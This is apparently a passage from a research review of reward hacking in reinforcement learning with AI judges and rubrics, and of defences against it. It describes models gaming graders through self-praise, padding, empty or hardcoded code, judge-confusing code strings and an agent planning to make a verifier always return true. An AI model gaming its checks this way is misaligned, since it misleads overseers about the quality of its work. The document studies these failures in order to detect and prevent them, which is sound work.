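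Even an experienced engineer can react only to flaws that are apparent by their next message. Suppose an agent writes an invoice endpoint that shows any customer's invoices to anyone with an account. The engineer opens an invoice, sees the right amount and asks for a download button. The training data then records a neutral or positive reaction, and the model learns to write more code like that. When a customer discovers the flaw four months later, nothing links the discovery to the original session.

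A developer could try to make that connection by tracing each later bug report, reversal or security fix to the change that caused it. This would catch some flaws that immediate reactions cannot, but the signal would arrive late, often after a newer model had replaced the one responsible. It would also be incomplete, because bug reports seldom cover maintainability, and unused code produces no complaints.

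Training could also simulate the later work. An agent could make several follow-up changes to each patch, and the patch would earn a higher reward if those changes went well. This would take much more compute. With 16 attempts per task and four follow-up changes to each, every task would need 64 additional runs. The signal might also be weak, because Pan and colleagues found no clear difference in later success between developers' code and agents' code that had passed all its tests.

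### Whether checking is now harder than producing

The Qwen team argues that coding agents have reversed the old intuition that checking a solution is easier than finding one. None of the experiments compares the two directly, and whether the claim holds depends on what counts as producing a solution. An agent can produce a plausible patch in minutes, and establishing that it has no hidden flaws may take much longer. But a plausible patch isn't yet a solution, and producing one that is known to be good includes checking it.

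*The Verification Horizon* cites Rice's theorem as theoretical support. The theorem implies that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property. But it is still possible to prove something about a particular program, as Claude did for 123 open-source libraries.

One of Huang and colleagues' experiments suggests that checking a solution can still be easier than producing one. Their judge could solve only 43% of SWE-bench Verified, yet its selections raised a stronger model's score from 48% to 50.6%. Selection by tests alone left that model at 46.8%. However, the judge had a major advantage because it could see the project's real fix, which nobody has in ordinary work.

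The Qwen team also claims that no fixed reward stays effective as models improve. Part of this follows from how GRPO compares attempts at the same task, since a reward based on tests provides no training signal once every attempt passes. Harder tasks solve that problem without any change to the reward. Exploitation of the reward is more serious because the model keeps getting rewarded while its work gets worse, as happened in the Qwen run without a monitor. The researchers kept adding new shortcuts to the monitor's list during training, but they compared this only with having no monitor, so the experiment doesn't show that a monitor with a fixed list would have failed.

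The claim is too strong for properties that people can specify completely. A proof checker with a correct specification of sorting will reject a wrong sorting program no matter how capable its author is. The claim is more convincing for maintainability, because nobody has such a specification for it. *The Verification Horizon* acknowledges that pass-or-fail rewards can't distinguish a patch that fixes the cause of a bug from one that only hides the symptom. A grader like Gagar's can, but only while it is still capable enough to identify which patch fixes the cause.

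## How models exploit judges and rubrics

A grader like Gagar's can reward qualities that tests miss, but it also makes mistakes. If a model can raise its score by triggering those mistakes, training will encourage it to do so. The model then earns more reward for work that is no better, and sometimes worse, which is called reward hacking.

### How a biased score misleads training

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write an AI judge's score as a sum:

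judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Bias is a judge's consistent preference for something other than quality, such as length or a confident tone. It persists over thousands of attempts, while noise, which is random variation, mostly cancels out.

A bias that adds the same amount to every attempt does no harm under GRPO, which compares each attempt with its group's average. The trouble starts when some attempts benefit more than others. In this invented example, attempt C ends by praising its own thoroughness, which adds 0.25 to its score:

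| Attempt | True quality | Bias | Judge's score | Advantage from true quality | Advantage from judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | +1.52 | +0.45 |
| B | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | +0.17 | −0.45 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.80 | −0.51 | +1.34 |
| D | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | −1.18 | −1.34 |

Training on the judge's score reinforces C three times as much as A, the best attempt, even though training on true quality would make attempts like C less likely.

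Training generally favours any change that gains more score from the bias than it loses from lower quality. Early in training, a model can often improve its work, so quality and score rise together. Once real improvements become harder to find, exploiting the bias may be the easier way to gain reward. For example, the average score might rise from 0.55 to 0.75 to 0.90 while true quality rises from 0.50 to 0.60 and then falls to 0.55. A developer who sees only the score would think the model was still improving.

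### Planting a known bias

Nobody can observe true quality directly, so Wang, Hao and colleagues planted a bias of known size. One AI judge scored each answer against a rubric, and another added 0.5 if the answer had a certain feature. The four features tested were particular words, a phrase of blessing, self-praise and a fixed format. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the combined score and tracked the first judge's score separately. They ran each bias once on instruction-following tasks and once on health questions.

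The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs, starting after 68 to 478 training steps. Within each subject, it started sooner when the feature had tended to appear in good answers early in training. In both subjects, it took longest to start exploiting self-praise, which was more common in poor answers. This pattern may arise because training reinforces a feature by accident when it appears in good answers, but it is tentative because the model learned to exploit the bonus in only three runs per subject.

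Rewarding self-praise also did the most damage. The model scored 42.8 on a health benchmark before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias, but only 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

Using a different AI judge may not reveal the problem. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark graded by a language model, the self-praising model trained on instruction-following scored 10.5, while the one trained without the bonus scored 8.5. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's judge may reward the same features.

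The researchers also built an agent that looks for exploitation in training logs. It compares early answers with late ones, proposes a shortcut the model may have learned, counts how often it appears, and narrows down when it began. It sees the combined score but not the bonus. The best version missed the estimated starting point by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors, which examined each step separately, found nothing in three of the six runs. Comparing answers across training helps because a sentence of self-praise becomes suspicious only when it spreads to most answers.

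In all six runs, the model exploited a single planted bias, so this comparison doesn't measure false alarms. Natural biases may also be harder to tell apart.

### Mistakes that grow during training

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied judges with only their natural flaws. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions, with a separate rubric for each question. One set of runs used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and another used the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded some of the answers with the same rubrics, but its grades did not affect training.

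Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as met. They then calculated how many of these new credits the panel unanimously rejected, counting each criterion by its weight:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel models reject / weight of all new credits

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, most of what the model was newly learning to get credit for was wrong, according to the panel. With GPT-OSS-120B, the rate stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

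Before a model trained against it, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical criteria and wrongly credited about 10%. That is reasonable for a cheap judge, but a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to its accuracy on answers from a model trained against it.

The researchers sorted 53,447 cases in which a judge wrongly gave credit into three types. In 36.0%, the answer met only part of a criterion, for example by giving a drug's dose but not the side effect the criterion also required. In 34.6%, the judge credited something the answer had only implied or left out. In the other 29.4%, the answer covered a related topic but not the specific point. The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the stronger one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both.

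Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, show how this affects the work over a longer run. They also trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and every 20 steps they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the same answers to questions from a separate benchmark. In medicine, both scores rose at first, but Claude's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's climbed to 72%. In science, Claude's score fell about 22 points from its peak by step 600.

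Claude has biases too, but a constant bias would shift all its scores equally, so it couldn't make them fall while the other judge's scores rose. A bias that changed as the answers changed could, so the researchers also examined the answers. Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit.

### When the rubric is the problem

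Part of a judge's error comes from applying the rubric wrongly and part from the rubric itself. Let J be the training judge's score, R the score a perfect judge would give using the same rubric, and Q the true quality:

J − Q = (J − R) + (R − Q)

If the judge's score J is 0.9, the score R a perfect judge would give under the same rubric is 0.7, and the work's true quality Q is 0.5, the judge's score is 0.4 too high. A perfect judge would remove only half of that error, because the other half comes from what the rubric leaves out or weighs badly.

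To look for rubric errors, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from before and after training, with and without the rubric. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when using the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% without it. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers improved by 1.07 points on completeness but lost 0.85 on factual correctness and 2.91 on conciseness.

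Criteria that required an answer to contain something made up 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, while those that checked whether claims were true or penalised unwanted content made up 8.6%. During training, answers became longer and made more claims, including more false ones. The researchers didn't train with rebalanced rubrics, so they haven't shown that the imbalance caused the decline. The judges that worked without a rubric were themselves language models with biases, although they had agreed with experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with each other.

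These experiments cover medicine, science and instruction-following, and none involved training a coding agent. A coding agent's reward usually includes tests, which limit how bad the work can get before it loses reward. Its rubric can also penalise padding, as Gagar's does. But a rubric that rewards comments, error handling and extra tests could encourage the same kind of bloat, and a judge could credit a patch for handling an error when the patch handles only one of two cases.

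### Empty programs and missing code

The known cases from code are cruder. For example, a model wrote empty programs when Yao and colleagues rewarded quality alone. Their later results suggest that smaller models are more vulnerable. In one experiment, the reward depended only on whether a type checker found problems. For the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, the share of programs that passed the type checker rose from 21.8% to 99.8%, but the share that passed the tests fell from 19.7% to 4.4%. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the type checker pass rate rose from 15.8% to 94.4%, and the test pass rate fell only from 59.0% to 56.5%.

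*PurpCode* (2025) describes the same problem in security training. The reward was 1 for a response with no detected security flaw and 0 otherwise, and models learned that writing no code is always secure. The revised reward was 1 only for a response that contained secure code, and 0.8 for a refusal with no code. Refusals still earned some reward because a model should refuse malicious requests.

On these tasks alone, the model would still get a higher expected reward by refusing whenever it had less than an 80% chance of writing secure code. To discourage this, the training also includes ordinary programming tasks and basic security questions, where an unnecessary refusal gets no reward.

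A developer without tests can use a rougher safeguard. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) compares the length of each program with that of one the model wrote for the same task before security training, and penalises large differences. This removes the reward for empty code, though it could also discourage a much shorter program that works better.

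Agents can also exploit a judge through the content they give it to evaluate. *Gaia2* (2026) reports that an agent learned to fill its actions with increasingly complicated strings of code, which led the AI judge to accept wrong results. Adding a general style check stopped this trick.

### Rewarding quality only after the tests pass

The usual remedy is to award points for quality only if the code passes its tests, so that an empty program earns nothing. But the tests can have gaps. Suppose the only test for a function that averages a list checks that it returns 3 for the list 2, 4:

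```python
def average(numbers: list[float]) -> float:
    return 3
```

Code written to handle only the tested cases can pass the tests, satisfy the type checker and be easy to read. It could earn full marks for quality from an analyser that has no information about the task. Kadam warns that such code can count as correct and still be impossible to maintain, and cites a training run at a leading AI company in which an agent planned to make a verification function always return true.

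The tests also don't correct a judge's bias among patches that pass. If all four attempts pass and the judge scores long comments higher, training reinforces the attempt with the longest comments, just as it reinforced the self-praise in the example above. Kadam notes that an attempt's length can distort a judge's score for readability, and found no code study that controls for length.

Rewarding quality can also improve code. In *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, Robeyns (2025) compared a model trained with an added reward for code quality to one trained without it. Experts who didn't know which model had written the code confirmed that the added reward improved quality, and the code was correct at least as often.

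### Changing which criteria count

A fixed rubric gives a model the same shortcuts at every step. If "well organised" appears in thousands of rubrics and a bulleted summary always satisfies the judge, the model soon learns to write one every time. Rubric Dropout, the method that Yang, Guo and colleagues propose, makes such shortcuts less dependable:

1. At each training step, the system randomly ignores 30% to 50% of a rubric's criteria but keeps at least three.
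2. It scores all attempts at the same question on the same remaining criteria, so that their scores are comparable.
3. It makes a new random selection at the next step.
4. It uses the full rubric for evaluation.

The judge already marks every criterion in one call, so this adds no judging cost.

Suppose two attempts each score 3 points above the group's average. One gains all 3 from a single criterion, while the other gains 1 from each of three criteria. If each criterion independently has a 50% chance of being ignored, both attempts still lead by 1.5 points on average. But the first loses its whole lead half the time, and the second does so only one time in eight. An attempt that does well on many criteria therefore gets a steadier reward than one that exploits a single criterion. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition and haven't shown that it explains their results.

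The table shows the results for their largest model, with 8 billion parameters. Claude graded the answers, and the late averages cover steps 400 to 600:

| Subject and method | Claude's highest score | Claude's late average | Criteria wrongly credited by the training judge (late average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.4% |
| Medicine, about half the criteria ignored | 31.5% | 30.1% | 37.2% |
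| Science, full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| Science, about half the criteria ignored | 69.8% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. In science, the score still fell 16.4 points after its peak, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric. A developer who trained with the full rubric and saved the model at its peak would have got a better model than one who used dropout and kept training. Each condition had only one run. For the smallest model, ignoring half the criteria gave no improvement in medicine.

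Dropout works less well when several criteria measure nearly the same thing. With three such criteria, each with a 50% chance of being ignored, dropout ignores all three at once only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and keeps or ignores each group as a whole. This further improved Claude's scores in both subjects and at every model size. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the attempts lowered scores. In medicine, the late average was 27.0%, lower than with the unchanged rubric.

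The Qwen team argues that verifiers have to change as the model improves. Rubric Dropout changes the reward at every step, but only by choosing among existing criteria, so it can't penalise a flaw that none of them covers.

### Attacking the rubric before training

Cognition had the authors of its FrontierCode rubrics try to exploit them before anyone used them. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, automate a similar process with several AI agents. One of their examples is a rubric for a question about the capital of France that checks only whether the answer names Paris. An answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks. Their system, RubricArmor, repairs such gaps in rounds:

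1. An attacker writes an answer that should satisfy every criterion but contains a serious defect.
2. A grader checks that the answer really gets full marks, and a separate judge confirms that the defect is present and makes the answer substantially worse.
3. A repair agent revises the rubric.
4. The system keeps the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer agrees that the new criteria detect the defect without damaging other valid criteria.

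The process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision. The number of criteria barely grows, so most of the improvement seems to come from better criteria rather than more of them.

The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Across nine sets of pairs, the better answer scored higher 77.1% of the time under the repaired rubrics, compared with 74.0% under the best rival method and 70.1% under rubrics written from a single prompt. On the two sets about code, accuracy was 72.6% and 71.7% with the repaired rubrics, compared with 69.2% and 69.0% with the single-prompt rubrics.

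Having the attacker write deliberately bad answers seems to be important. Accuracy across the nine sets was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects, and 72.8% when it wrote answers that satisfied the rubric but didn't try to make them bad.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues then used the repaired rubrics to train three small models on general chat requests. They didn't train a coding agent. On a measure that corrects for answer length, one model's win rate against a reference model rose from 15.6% to 24.3%, compared with 22.8% when it was trained with the best rival's rubrics. The repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. The researchers call this indirect evidence of less reward hacking, because models often exploit rubrics by writing longer answers.

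The attacker can find, and the judge can confirm, only the kinds of defect they are able to recognise. If neither detects that `distinct()` fails on a column of geometric points, the repaired rubric for Django's duplicate-menu bug will still give full marks to a patch that uses it.

### Judges that inspect the result

A judge that runs the program or checks its output relies less on the agent's account. *OpenComputer* (2026) compares two ways of grading agents that operate desktop software. A program that read the application's state agreed with people on 113 of 120 tasks, while an AI judge that relied mainly on the agent's log and screenshots agreed on 95. The AI judge could miss, for instance, text that had scrolled out of view in a terminal.

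An AI judge can also gather its own evidence. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes a system that breaks a grading question into small checks and runs them in the live application. This made the rewards more accurate and the trained agents more successful. But the survey lists keeping judges reliable during long training as an unsolved problem, and *OpenComputer* compared the two graders without training a model against either.

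Inspection mainly reduces J − R, the error in applying the rubric. A judge that starts the invoice service and logs in as Alice can confirm that she sees the right invoice. But it has no reason to log in as Bob unless the rubric mentions access by other customers or the judge thinks of it.

### Keeping a judge out of training

A developer can detect exploitation by regularly grading a sample of work with a judge whose scores never enter the reward. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the weaker judge, the panel's score peaked much earlier than the training score, which peaked at or near the final checkpoint and so never indicated that training should stop.

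Stronger judges are often too expensive to grade every attempt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, but Yang, Guo and colleagues needed to run it only once every 20 training steps. If the scores it gives fall for several checks in a row while the training score rises, the developer can return to an earlier version of the model.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no second judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers measure how likely it would be to write the same answers without it:

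gap = average of [log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | question and rubric)]

The gap is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the model learns to answer as if it could see the rubric. In all four main runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of it. But because the gap relies on the rubric, it can't show whether the model is learning the wrong things from the rubric itself.

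Developers can also test a judge before using it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tests which previously published tricks a model learns when it trains against a particular judge. Developers can use such a test to reject judges that models readily exploit, but it covers only tricks that somebody has already found.

For coding agents, the separate evaluation could use hidden tests, exploits or human reviewers. A second AI judge that uses the same criteria as the training grader, as in the evaluation of Gagar, can expose mistakes in how the grader applied those criteria but not flaws in the criteria. Maintainers could find both kinds of error by reviewing patches blind and without a rubric at several points during training.
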